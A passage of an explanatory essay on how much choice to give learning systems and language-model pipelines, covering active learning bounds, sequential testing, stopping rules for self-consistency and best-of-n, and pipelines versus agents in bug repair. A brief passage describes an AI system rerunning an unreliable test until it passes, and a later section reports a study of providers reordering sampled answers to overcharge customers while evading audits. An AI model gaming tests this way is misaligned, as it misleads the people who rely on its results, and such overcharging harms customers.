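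CAL can only accept or skip whichever example comes next. Gonen and colleagues give an example, equivalent to finding the setting of 20 hidden switches, in which this restriction leads to far more questions than necessary. Twenty of the available questions each ask whether a particular switch is on. About a million others each ask whether the whole setting is one particular combination. A learner that can pick any question asks the 20 useful ones. CAL meets the questions in random order and asks the useless ones too, because it can't yet infer their answers. It has at least a 37 per cent chance of asking more than 24,000 questions.

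The disagreement coefficient depends on the correct rule and on how the examples are distributed. Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang introduced the star number for guarantees that cover every case. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) defines it as the size of the largest set of examples where, as in Dasgupta's circle, you can start from some rule and change the label of any one example, without changing the rest, by switching to another rule. The star number is 2 for thresholds and 2*d* for rules that compare one of *d* features with a cut-off. It is infinite for linear classifiers with two or more features, because a circle can hold any number of points.

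Hanneke and Yang's *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) finds that, in the worst case without noise, active learning clearly improves on passive learning when the star number is far below *d*/ε, where *d* now measures the complexity of the rules. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026), their result shows that the star number determines when a learner that picks from a pool can reach the logarithmic rate, and that only a fairly limited family of rules allows this rate.

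*Activized Learning* (2012) proves a more optimistic theorem that seems to conflict with this. If labels contain no errors, a designer can turn any passive learner into an active one that needs fewer labels once the required error is small enough, for every nontrivial rule and distribution. But the required error may have to be very small. On a circle of 1,000 points, the large saving begins only when the required error is below 0.001, and on a circle of a million points, only when it is below one in a million.

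### When labels contain mistakes

Real labels contain mistakes, and often no rule available to the learner fits all of them. Let β be the error rate of the best available rule, and let ε now be the additional error that the learner may make. Hanneke (2025) proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* that, for every class of rules, choosing which examples to label reduces the leading term of the label count, the part that dominates as ε becomes small. Active learning multiplies this term by a factor proportional to β. Up to a constant factor, the leading term is about a twentieth of its size in passive learning if the best rule is wrong on 5 per cent of examples, and about a hundredth if it is wrong on 1 per cent.

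In both kinds of learning the leading term grows as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it. The ratio between the two leading terms therefore stays the same as ε falls, whereas with binary search on the noiseless threshold it kept growing.

In earlier general analyses, the leading term for active learning also contained the disagreement coefficient or something like it, which could cancel the benefit. Hanneke removed it. On Dasgupta's circle β is zero, so the leading term disappears, but the circle shows that the remaining smaller terms can be about as large as the whole passive count. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that exponential savings typically appear only for relatively simple rules and under favourable kinds of noise.

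### Picking from a pool or inventing the question

A learner that picks from a pool can only ask about examples that happened to be collected. With free choice, it could invent any example and ask for its label, which researchers call a membership query.

If a learner can ask about any position in the plane, not just the points on Dasgupta's circle, it can find the line with a few dozen labels instead of 1,000. A line that cuts off one point of the circle also divides the rest of the plane, and far from the circle about half of all positions lie on its positive side. By asking about those positions, the learner can find the line's direction and distance by binary search.

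Sharma asks when a pool can do as well as invented queries for linear classifiers. If the boundary passes through the origin, only an example's direction from the origin matters. To imitate an invented query, the learner waits until the pool supplies an example in almost the same direction. An example in almost the opposite direction works too, with its label reversed. For every distribution that meets two conditions, this achieves nearly the same label count as free choice:

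- No boundary through the origin has a positive probability of containing an example. Otherwise many examples might lie exactly on the correct boundary, where a nearby direction could have the wrong label.
- Every range of directions, however narrow, has a positive probability when combined with the opposite range. Otherwise the example that the learner is waiting for might never arrive.

With *n* features and a permitted failure probability of δ, the learner then needs on the order of *n* log<sup>3</sup> *n* × log(*n*/(εδ)) labels. Invented queries need at least on the order of *n* log(1/ε), so both counts grow only as the logarithm of 1/ε. But the extra factor of log<sup>3</sup> *n* isn't negligible. Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 140,000 labels for 100 features, an error of 0.001 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, which is more than the roughly *n*/ε, or 100,000, that a passive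 learner would need. The guarantee becomes useful at lower error rates, such as one in a million, where it gives about 210,000 labels compared with 100 million for a passive learner.

If either condition fails, a learner restricted to a pool can lose almost all of the benefit. Sharma constructs distributions on which a pool learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach error ε, while a learner that invents its own queries needs on the order of log(1/ε). At an error of 0.001, that is roughly 1,000 labels versus 10. More unlabelled data doesn't help, because either the useful examples never appear in the pool or the learner can't substitute nearby ones.

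Even when both conditions hold, the learner may need an enormous pool. With three or more features, for any fixed budget of unlabelled examples, some distribution meets both conditions but still requires the pool learner to use on the order of 1/ε labels. The pool can also need to be very large for ordinary distributions if the boundary doesn't have to pass through the origin. Sharma cites an earlier lower bound for normally distributed examples. It implies that a learner with a logarithmic label count must sometimes inspect about *e*<sup>1/ε</sup> unlabelled examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is a 44-digit number at an error of 0.01.

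Pools do better when the boundary passes through the origin and extreme examples are rare, as in a normal distribution. With a pool of fixed size, the number of labels needed is then close to logarithmic in 1/ε, where ε is the error. For some distributions with heavier tails, it grows as 1/ε<sup>(*n*−2)/*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of features. With ten features and an error of 0.001, this is about 250 labels, compared with 10 at the logarithmic rate and 1,000 at the passive rate.

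Free choice is less practical when people do the labelling, because an invented image halfway between a 3 and an 8 may not have a correct label. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) notes that people can't judge such queries accurately, although automated laboratories have used them successfully because an instrument supplies the answer.

A designer can instead add another kind of question to the menu. Suppose a drug works only between two unknown doses, which may be very close together. If a researcher can ask only whether a given dose works, finding the range with error ε may take on the order of 1/ε trials, as on the circle. If the researcher can also ask whether the effect is rising or falling at that dose, one binary search finds the dose with the strongest effect and two more find the ends of the range. For an error of 0.001, this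 takes about 30 answers instead of 1,000.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues proved a general version of this result for rules based on a polynomial in one variable. The learner must be able to ask about the sign of the polynomial and of each relevant derivative. If it can't ask about any one of these, the worst-case count returns to 1/ε. With two variables, such as dose and timing, asking about derivatives no longer prevents this. The kinds of questions available can therefore matter far more than the number of options.

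*Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) considers questions about whole groups, such as whether all the examples in a region are negative. One such question would show whether the circle has any positive points, and if it has just one, about ten more would find it. The paper studies the trade-off between asking fewer questions and needing a more complex language to ask them. The number of questions can also understate the work, since a labeller may have to inspect every example in a group before answering.

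### How many rounds of labelling are enough

Binary search needs a new decision after every label, which is impractical if experts label examples in batches or the model takes hours to retrain. In the threshold example, a learner that spaces *m* labels evenly across the remaining range divides that range by *m* + 1 each round. To show how much is lost with fewer rounds, the table gives the fewest labels that will narrow the range to a thousandth of its original size, and the share of the reduction captured.

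| Rounds | Labels per round | Total labels | Share captured, plain scale | Share captured, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 95% | 60% |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 98% | 78% |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 99% | 91% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

As in the clinical trial, a single revision captures nearly all of the reduction on the plain scale but still leaves the learner with six times the minimum.

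Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for their polynomial rules. To label a pool of *n* examples without error, their learner needs about *n*<sup>α</sup>/α queries in 1 + 2/α rounds on average. The designer chooses α, and the formula leaves out a factor for the polynomial's degree. For a million examples, this gives about 2,000 queries in 5 rounds or 130 in 9.

With noisy labels, large batches do less harm, because the learner needs many labels at each stage anyway to average out the mistakes. Gentile, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Fast Rates in Pool-Based Batch Active Learning*, analyse a method that works in stages:

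1. Choose a varied set of examples from the pool, so that every remaining example is similar to some of them.
2. Get their labels and fit a linear model.
3. Let the model label the examples it is confident about, and remove these from the pool.
4. Halve the confidence cut-off and repeat with the examples that remain.

The method improves at the best possible rate per label, and the number of times it retrains the model grows at most logarithmically with the pool size. For a pool of a million examples with moderate noise, it needs on the order of 1,000 labels and about five stages, ignoring constants and the number of features. A batch can also contain on the order of 1,000 labels without worsening the rate.

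Gentile and colleagues distinguish the number of batches sent to labellers from the number of times the model learns from them. If a stage needs 240 labels and experts can handle 100 at a time, the labels arrive in three batches, but the method updates the model only after the third. Retraining after every batch may therefore be unnecessary. The analysis assumes that some rule in the model's class describes the labels' true probabilities, which is hard to check in advance.

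### Gains over random sampling in practice

Experiments with real datasets have produced much less consistent savings. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) compared several selection methods with random sampling on three collections of photographs. Each learner received labels for 500 photographs per round, up to a total of 10,000 to 30,000, and the researchers ran every experiment 20 times. Selection alone improved average accuracy by only 1 to 4 per cent.

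Two other techniques, augmentation and semi-supervised learning, improved it by up to 60 per cent with randomly chosen photographs. Augmentation adds altered copies of the labelled images. Semi-supervised learning uses additional data that needs no new labels for the task, in this case to pretrain the network. When Werner and colleagues used the best combination of both on each collection, some selection methods still beat random sampling by a small margin, and those methods were about equally good. Selection also required much more computation, because it meant training a new model in every round, 20 to 60 in total.

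Lopez, Loh and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit in *Active learning for photonic crystals*. They trained a network to predict the band gap of a patterned material, the range of light frequencies that cannot pass through it. Every label required a physical simulation. The learner started with 50 random structures, then repeatedly selected from a dataset of 11,376 the 50 structures with the least certain band gap predictions. On average over ten runs, it needed 935 labels to match the accuracy that random sampling reached with 2,500, a 2.7-fold reduction (95 per cent confidence interval 2.5 to 2.9).

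These results are closer than they look, because one compares accuracy and the other compares numbers of labels. When extra labels raise accuracy only slowly, a large saving in labels can amount to a small gain in accuracy. For example, if doubling the number of randomly sampled labels raises accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent, a method that needs half as many labels as random sampling would also raise accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent with the same number of labels, a relative gain of 2.5 per cent.

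The tasks also differ in ways that probably favour the photonics learner. Its labels came from a simulation, so they contained practically no mistakes. It chose 50 examples at a time instead of 500, so it could respond to new labels more often. Its uncertainty was also a fairly reliable guide to which structures it predicted worse. Pretraining might explain some of the difference, since Lopez and colleagues' network learned from scratch. Augmentation doesn't, because they also used rotated, reflected and shifted copies of their structures. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time across both tasks, so their relative importance is unclear.

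Selecting which examples to label has produced both large savings in labels and failures in wildlife monitoring. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026) reviewed 164 studies, mostly of sound recordings and camera-trap photographs. Seven reported a reduction in labels compared with random sampling, averaging 64 per cent, almost the same as in photonics. But one selection method never outperformed its baseline on long recordings of the environment, another did worse than random sampling over much of its test, and a third method saved no labels.

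The review gives several reasons for such failures. A learner with very few labels is poor at identifying which examples would help it most. In a large batch, the most uncertain examples may be nearly identical, so labelling all of them adds little. The methods that failed used a single criterion, such as uncertainty or variety, while the largest gains came from methods that combined the two. People also tend to find uncertain examples difficult, and may take longer to label them or have to skip them.

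Repetitive data can make a selection method look better than it is. If an archive contains thousands of nearly identical photographs of the same antelope, a small random sample may be enough to train a good model. A study that compares active learning with labelling the entire archive could report a 99 per cent reduction in labelling, even though random sampling would have achieved most of it.

Differences in experimental settings add to the confusion. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, tested more than 4.6 million combinations of datasets, selection methods, batch sizes and other settings. They argue that two studies with different settings will agree only by chance. Even differences in how the same selection method was implemented had a surprisingly large effect on the results. In an earlier study they discuss, random sampling beat most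 selection methods in 89 per cent of experiments.

Most comparisons also leave out the labels needed to check the finished model. McEwen and colleagues point out that the examples a learner chooses are unsuitable for this because they include too many difficult cases. Lopez and colleagues tested their models on a further 1,500 structures. Including the simulations for those structures brings the totals to 2,435 labels with active learning and 4,000 with random sampling, and reduces the saving from a factor of 2.7 to 1.6. A project that can check its model with fewer labels would keep more of the saving.

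A designer considering active learning could therefore start with augmentation and pretraining, which usually take less computation and may bring larger gains, and then compare active learning with random sampling in a small pilot. Active learning can realistically save more than half of the training labels where labels are accurate and the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, but it isn't safe to assume a saving that large.

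### Learning from another learner's actions

The examples one model chooses may be less useful to another, a problem that McEwen and colleagues warn of in archives built with active learning. Psychologists found the same effect in yoked learners, who received examples that someone else had chosen. In reinforcement learning the effect can be much stronger, because a learner's actions determine which situations it encounters.

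Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with pairs of programs that learned to play Atari video games. In each pair, the active learner played the game and learned from the results. The passive learner had the same design and trained on the same data in the same order, but never chose a move during training. They adapted the idea from a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled pairs of young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

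The passive program generally failed to learn to play well from data that was enough for the active program. Across 57 games, the two programs preferred different moves in more than three quarters of situations on average. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to moves that the active program seldom made. If the passive program overestimates the value of such a move, the data contains little to correct it. An active program that made the same mistake would try the move, get a poor result and lower its estimate.

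Starting from a skilled player didn't solve the problem. In another experiment, the researchers trained a program, copied it, and froze the original so that it kept playing without learning. The copy continued to train on the original's play, but its performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games.

The passive program did better when the active one made more random moves, because the data then covered more of the alternatives. A larger store of past games also helped somewhat, but mostly delayed the decline. More training on the same data made the results worse.

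Limited choice worked much better. Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive program play some games of its own and mixed them into its training data. When 10 to 20 per cent of the data came from its own play, the gap between the programs shrank substantially. At 50 per cent the gap disappeared, so on these games a learner that controlled half of its experience got the full benefit of controlling all of it.

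These percentages come from a simple test that Ostrovski and colleagues did not present as a full investigation. Their programs also learned from scratch and used much smaller networks than current language models. A pretrained model may need less experience of its own, or a different kind, and the Atari results can't show how much. They do suggest an inexpensive experiment in which a designer training a model on recorded actions replaces a tenth of the recordings with the model's own attempts and measures the difference.

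## Deciding when to stop

A system that can't choose its questions can still decide when it has asked enough. This is the narrowest useful choice, because the system only ever has two options, to stop or to carry on. Since stopping ends the plan, a ten-step plan allows only ten different courses, compared with the 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, that two options at every step would otherwise allow. Whenever the system stops, it has taken only steps that the designer scheduled, in the scheduled order.

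### Wald's test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test in which the tester decides after each observation whether to take another. For example, the test can be used when observations vary with a standard deviation of 1 around an average that is either 0 or δ, and the tester accepts a 5 per cent chance of mistaking either average for the other.

1. Start a running total at zero.
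2. After each observation *x*, add δ*x* − δ²/2. This is the logarithm of how many times as likely *x* is if the average is δ than if it is 0.
3. Stop and decide on δ if the total reaches ln 19, or about 2.94. Stop and decide on 0 if it falls to −2.94. Otherwise take another observation.

The number 19 comes from the error rate, since 95 to 5 is 19 to 1. If the true average is δ, the total ends at 2.94 in 95 per cent of tests and at −2.94 in the rest, so its average final value is 2.65. Each observation adds δ²/2 on average, so the test needs about 2.65/(δ²/2), or 5.3/δ², observations.

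A tester who fixes the sample size *n* in advance compares the sample average with δ/2. For a 5 per cent error rate, δ/2 must equal 1.645 standard errors. The standard error is 1/√*n*, so *n* = 10.8/δ². For a shift of half a standard deviation (δ = 0.5), the fixed test needs 43 observations, while Wald's test needs an average of 21.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) reports that it needs on average 41 per cent fewer observations than a fixed-sample test when both error rates are 20 per cent, 51 per cent fewer when they are 5 per cent and 64 per cent fewer when they are 0.1 per cent. When the two error rates are equal, the reduction is always between 36 and 75 per cent.

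These figures are calculated as if evidence arrived continuously. When it arrives in separate observations, the total usually overshoots its threshold, so the test gathers slightly more evidence than it needs. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) corrected for this and saved a further 2.3 to 8.4 per cent in simulations with a 1 per cent error rate.

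The saving also shrinks if neither hypothesis is true. If the real average is halfway between 0 and δ, the total drifts in neither direction and the test needs about 8.7/δ² observations, only a fifth fewer than the fixed sample. With 0.1 per cent error rates, the test would need more observations than the fixed sample.

### How much of the saving a single look captures

Clinical trials usually schedule a few interim looks at the data and may stop at any of them. *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation* (Jennison, 2024) gives the smallest average sample sizes for trials with a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a useless treatment and a 10 per cent chance of missing a useful one. The limit in the last row comes from Wald's test with the same error rates.

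| Interim looks | Average sample, relative to a fixed trial | Share of Wald's saving captured | Largest possible sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 73.0% | 53% | 113% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 68% | 123% |
| 4 | 58.8% | 80% | 138% |
| 9 | 54.2% | 89% | 160% |
| 19 | 51.7% | 94% | 180% |
| After every observation | 48.8% | 100% | No limit |

One interim look at the data achieves about half of the saving, and four achieve about 80 per cent. But an unlucky trial needs more patients than a trial with a fixed sample size. If the largest sample may exceed the fixed sample by only 5 per cent, one look still saves 25 per cent of the patients, but 19 looks save 39 per cent, compared with 48 per cent without that limit.

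*Optimal multistage designs for randomised clinical trials with continuous outcomes* (Wason, Mander and Thompson, 2011) considers a trial that needs 155 patients per group with a fixed sample. If the treatment has no effect, the best design with one interim look needs an average of 108 per group, a reduction 57 per cent as large as the one from Wald's test. If the treatment works, the same design needs an average of 131. Actual trials often save less because they require very strong evidence to stop early. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) puts the typical saving at about 15 per cent for one popular set of cautious thresholds.

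A stopping rule also has to allow stopping when success looks unlikely. He, Cro and Billot (2025), in *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials*, redesigned a trial of steroids for septic shock with two well-timed interim analyses that could stop it only for success. If the steroids had no effect, the trial would use an average of 3,567 patients out of a maximum of 3,575. Likewise, a town's assistant that could stop only after finding an answer would use its whole budget on every question the archive can't answer.

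The timing of the looks matters less. In a second trial, He and colleagues moved the two looks from one third and two thirds of the way through to 57 and 76 per cent. This reduced the average sample by only 3.7 per cent if the treatment worked.

### When rejected candidates are gone

Wald's test only has to decide between two hypotheses. Picking the best of several candidates is harder, especially if the system can't go back to one it has rejected.

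In the secretary problem, an employer interviews *n* candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one immediately, knowing only how they compare with those already seen. The rule most likely to hire the best candidate rejects the first fraction *x* of the candidates and then hires the first who is better than everyone before. If the best candidate comes a fraction *t* of the way through the sequence, after the initial rejections, the employer hires them only if the best of the earlier candidates was among those initially rejected, which has probability *x*/*t*. Averaging over all positions gives a success rate of *x* ln(1/*x*). This is highest when *x* is 1/e, or about 37 per cent, and the success rate is then also 1/e.

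With 100 candidates, an employer who picks a position in advance hires the best one 1 per cent of the time, and an employer who can interview everyone before choosing always does. An employer who can only decide when to stop can hire the best about 37 per cent of the time, which captures 36 per cent of the gain. The share is much larger if the employer only needs a good candidate. By lowering their standards as candidates run out, an employer can hire someone who ranks better than fourth on average, however many candidates there are. A random pick from 100 has an average rank of 50.5, so deciding when to stop captures at least 94 per cent of the possible improvement in average rank.

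The prophet inequality applies when offers have money values and the system knows how likely each value is. It compares the system with a prophet who foresees every offer and takes the largest. Let *T* be half of what the prophet earns on average. A system that accepts the first offer worth at least *T* earns at least *T* on average.

- The system earns *T*, before any excess, with probability *p*, which contributes *pT*.
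- It reaches each offer with probability at least 1 − *p*, so it also collects at least that fraction of the total expected excess over *T*. This total is at least the prophet's average minus *T*, which is *T* again, so it contributes at least (1 − *p*)*T*.

No rule can guarantee a larger fraction. Suppose the first offer is always worth 1, and the second is worth 100 with a 1 per cent chance and otherwise nothing. Taking either offer earns 1 on average, while the prophet earns 1.99. Choosing when to stop captures none of the extra 0.99, because the first offer gives no information about the second. But a fully autonomous system couldn't see the future either, so the prophet's earnings overstate the value of full autonomy.

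### Choosing the order of inspection as well

A language model's drafts don't disappear when the system asks for another. It can keep the best one so far, and what limits the search is the cost of each further look. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem in 1979 for options that differ in cost and in their likely value. For an option that costs *c* to inspect and has an unknown value *X*, he defined a reservation value *z* by

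*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)]

where E means the average. If the system already has something worth *z*, inspecting this option just breaks even. Weitzman's rule is to inspect options in order of reservation value, highest first, and stop when the best find so far is worth at least as much as the reservation value of every remaining option.

Suppose an answer from the town's archive is worth 20 units. Searching the council minutes uses up 1 unit and finds the answer 30 per cent of the time. Reading the scanned maps uses up 6 units and finds it 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the minutes contain it. The rule starts with the minutes because they have a reservation value of 16.7 and the maps 12.5, even though the maps on their own bring a net gain of 10 units and the minutes only 5.

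| Plan | Average net gain |
|---|---|
| Always search both | 10.2 |
| Maps first, stop if found | 11.0 |
| Minutes first, stop if found | 12.0 |

If the assistant has no choice, the best plan is to search both. Letting it decide when to stop captures all of the possible gain if it searches in the right order, and 44 per cent if it searches in the wrong one. The right order doesn't depend on what the assistant finds, so a designer who knows the costs and probabilities can calculate it beforehand and leave the assistant to decide only when to stop.

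A fixed list is enough only if the options are independent. If a failed search of the minutes made it less likely that the maps held the answer, the best order could change as results came in.

### Stopping rules for language models

Self-consistency draws many answers to one question from a language model and returns the most common one. Designers usually fix the number of answers in advance. Adaptive self-consistency stops early if one answer has a clear lead.

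*Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes the original stopping rule. After each answer, the rule estimates the probability that the leading answer really is more common than the runner-up, and stops sampling when this passes a set level. At 95 per cent, it stops after four identical answers, or when the leading answer is ahead by six to one or eight to two. An easy question therefore takes four samples, while a hard one may take dozens.

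Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. It used up to 7.9 times fewer samples than drawing a fixed number, and lost less than 0.1 per cent in accuracy on average. Later rules use more information. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also takes account of the model's confidence in each answer. Its best result was a 70 per cent reduction in computation, with no loss of accuracy, for a small model answering school arithmetic problems. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) treats the decision as a sequential test, much as Wald did, and uses prior information about how often answers occur.

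Best-of-*n* can also stop early. In 2025, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi applied Weitzman's framework to it, treating each new draft as a box that takes compute to open. Their method learned its stopping threshold while generating drafts. It matched the quality of best-of-*n* with a fixed number of drafts, but generated 15 to 35 per cent fewer on average.

All these savings are measured against a large fixed budget, which may have been wasteful. If accuracy levels off after 12 samples, a designer who always draws 12 instead of 40 also saves 70 per cent, without any run-time choice. A fair test would compare a system that chooses when to stop with one that always draws the same number of samples as the first draws on average.

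*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) tested ways of shortening the reasoning of seven models on the GPQA science questions. A fixed cap on length, tuned beforehand, reduced the cost by 39 per cent and got 87.5 per cent of answers right, compared with 88.3 per cent for full reasoning. An automatic method with its own caps and a rule for stopping sooner reduced the cost by 60 per cent, but its accuracy fell to 85.7 per cent. With the same caps and the stopping rule switched off, accuracy was 87.0 per cent, so stopping early accounted for 1.2 points of the loss.

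### Lower cost or higher quality

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, May 2026) provides a comparison at equal average cost. It studies systems that generate candidates, rank them with a cheap scorer, and check the best ones with an expensive but exact verifier. In the main experiments, generating and scoring a candidate cost 1 unit and checking one cost 10.

At those costs, the published algorithm first generates 8 candidates and checks up to 6 of them, starting with the highest-scoring. If none passes, it generates 32 more and checks up to 12, then 64 more and up to 24, and keeps doubling. The designer fixes this schedule in advance, and the scorer's ranking determines which candidates the algorithm checks. The system's only other choice is to stop when a candidate passes.

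| | Competition mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the adaptive method | 100% | 100% |
| Success of the best fixed budget at the same average cost | 74.4% | 88.0% |
| Cost of a fixed budget with 100% success, relative to the adaptive method | 2.9 times | 5.5 times |
| Cost of the cheapest budget for each problem in hindsight, relative to the adaptive method | 0.33 times | 0.24 times |

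The share captured depends on whether the designer wants to lower cost or solve more problems. If success has to stay at 100 per cent, the adaptive method captures about 74 per cent of the cost saving possible with hindsight in mathematics, and 86 per cent in programming. If average cost stays the same, the method captures the whole gain in solved problems in both domains, because it reaches 100 per cent success and no method can exceed that.

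Most of the advantage seems to come from differences in difficulty between problems, which a system has to discover by trying if it can't know them beforehand. Dughmi and colleagues also sorted the problems into five classes by how often the model solved them, and gave each class its own fixed budget. This used 13 per cent less compute than the adaptive method in mathematics and 7 per cent more in programming.

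However, the success rate was perfect because the method stops only when it has a correct answer, and the experiments included only problems that the model had solved at least once (27 of the 60 mathematics problems). On the others, it would never have stopped. A practical version would need a point at which to give up, and it would run longest on problems it can't solve, so its advantage over a fixed budget would probably be smaller.

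### Stopping on the wrong answer

Agreement among a model's answers is evidence of what the model usually answers, which may be wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer 80 per cent of the time, there is a 41 per cent chance that its first four answers will all be that answer, and the 95 per cent rule will then end the sampling. Drawing the full 40 samples wouldn't help, because the wrong answer would almost certainly win the vote. Suppose the town's assistant has found the parking by-law of 1974 but not its repeal. Every new answer based on the same documents will probably repeat that the ban applies, and only another search could correct the mistake.

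Agreement between two attempts is better evidence that an answer is correct when they use different methods, because they are less likely to share a mistake. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) has a model solve a problem once in words and once by writing a program, and considers stopping if the results match. Both attempts still come from one model, so they may still share some mistakes.

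Checking results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false positive. Teaching slides from the University of Washington (2023) describe a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, which rises to 8.3 per cent if the tester applies the same standard halfway through and again at the end. With ten equally spaced analyses the rate is about 19 per cent, and a tester who never stops checking will eventually find an effect that doesn't exist. Wald's test and the trials in Jennison's table avoid this by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

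An AI system that reruns an unreliable test until it passes makes the same mistake. If a broken program has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, it has a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Drawing new candidates until one passes is safe with an exact verifier, such as the one Dughmi and colleagues used. With a flawed verifier, the answer is only as reliable as the average accepted candidate, the same ceiling Iyengar's formula gives for best-of-*n*.

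Thresholds tuned on one set of questions may also fail on another. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, the automatic method could always find settings that lost no more than one percentage point on the questions used for tuning. In 95 of 175 tests on other questions, the loss exceeded one point.

### When the provider profits from carrying on

Many companies run language models for customers and charge for the computation used. A provider that uses self-consistency therefore earns more by drawing more answers than it needs. In September 2026, Qiu and colleagues found a way for a provider to do this even if it publishes its stopping rule and shows the customer every answer.

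Suppose the rule is to stop when any answer has appeared twice, and the model's first two answers are both "1974". An honest provider stops there and charges for two answers. A dishonest one draws another answer, gets "1991", and reports the sequence as 1974, 1991, 1974. The model did produce all three answers, and the provider has only changed their order. A customer who checks the sequence will find that the rule wasn't satisfied until the third answer. If the next draw is "2003", the provider can insert it before the last answer as well. This stops working when the model produces another "1974".

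The researchers simulated this with several models, using the 95 per cent rule. The table shows the extra answers per question for a small model, Llama-3.2-3B.

| Questions | Average | Median | Exceeded by one question in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 13.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Difficult science | 22.8 | 0 | 17 |
| Competition mathematics | 101 | 5 | 63 |

A few questions account for most of the overcharging. Hard questions allow more of it because the model's answers to them disagree more often, and customers would also expect a large bill for these questions.

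An auditor who knows how likely each answer is can test whether a sequence looks manipulated. But the provider can run the same test and stop just before the result becomes suspicious. The simulated provider did this and evaded the most powerful single-sequence audit that wrongly flags an honest provider at most 10 per cent of the time. Audits that combine many questions are more likely to detect the manipulation. The study shows that such overcharging is possible and profitable, but doesn't claim that any company does it.

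A flat price per question would remove the provider's incentive to carry on, but the provider would then profit from stopping too early. Customers could detect early stopping more easily than unnecessary work by including some questions whose answers they already know.

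## Choosing tools and next steps: fixed pipelines compared with agents

A system that decides only when to stop still follows its designer's plan. With more choice, it makes the plan itself, picking a tool and deciding what to do after each result. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts any loop the designer wrote in advance as part of a pipeline. A pipeline can therefore call a language model dozens of times, and repeat a step until a test passes, without being an agent.

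Pipelines led in software repair in 2024, but agents had the highest scores by 2026. The models changed a lot in between, so the most useful comparisons are the few that run both designs with the same model.

### One bug, two designs

Suppose the town's archive software has a bug. A search for documents up to the end of 1974 leaves out everything dated 31 December, because the program looks only for dates before that day. A resident reports the missing documents, and a language model has to fix the bug.

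A fixed pipeline like Agentless works in three stages:

1. Locate. The model reads the report and a list of the program's files, then names the files and functions most likely to contain the bug.
2. Repair. The software shows the model that code and asks for a correction 40 times, which produces 40 candidate patches.
3. Test. The model writes tests that should fail on the old program and pass on a corrected one. The software runs each patch against these tests and the program's existing ones, and submits the patch with the best results.

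An agent such as SWE-agent gets the same report, a command line and an editing tool. It might search the code for the word "date", open the search function, write a short script that reproduces the fault, change the comparison and run the script again. Suppose the script no longer reproduces the fault but an existing test fails, because the export function had been adding a day to make up for the bug. The agent can correct the export function too and rerun the tests. The pipeline can't do this because it chose its files before running anything. If none of its 40 patches changes the export function, it can only submit the patch that fails the fewest tests.

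The pipeline still contains some run-time choice. The model picks which files it will see in the second stage, and the third stage is best-of-*n*, using tests to select among the attempts. The designer fixes only the order of the stages and the number of attempts.

Many systems fall between these two designs. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) studied 80 repair systems that developers had entered by July 2025 on two public leaderboards for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from 12 Python projects. A patch counts as correct if it passes tests that the system can't see. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked.

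Martinez and Franch distinguish three kinds of control. With fixed execution, the software goes through the stages in a set order. With scaffolded execution, people define the stages and the permitted moves between them, and the model decides within those limits. With emergent autonomy, the model gets only a goal and some tools. A fixed pipeline can still use an agent within a stage. Nemotron-CORTEXA always locates the bug before repairing it, but an agent does part of the locating. Nemotron-CORTEXA solved 68.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 65.4 per cent for Amazon's scaffolded system and about 66 per cent for SWE-agent. These systems used different models, so we can't rank the designs by these scores, but Martinez and Franch found that no single architecture was consistently ahead.

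### Whether to search, what to search for and whether to search again

Answering questions from documents is a simpler case, because the system needs only one tool. In January 2026, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, compared three designs. The basic pipeline always searches once, using the user's own words. The enhanced pipeline adds three fixed components:

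- a router, which compares the question with labelled examples to determine whether it needs a search
- a rewriter, which replaces the question with a made-up answer, since an answer tends to look more like the documents than a question does
- a reranker, which re-sorts the 20 best matches.

The agent had none of these components. At each step, it could only answer or search, wording its queries as it liked, so it had bounded choice rather than full autonomy.

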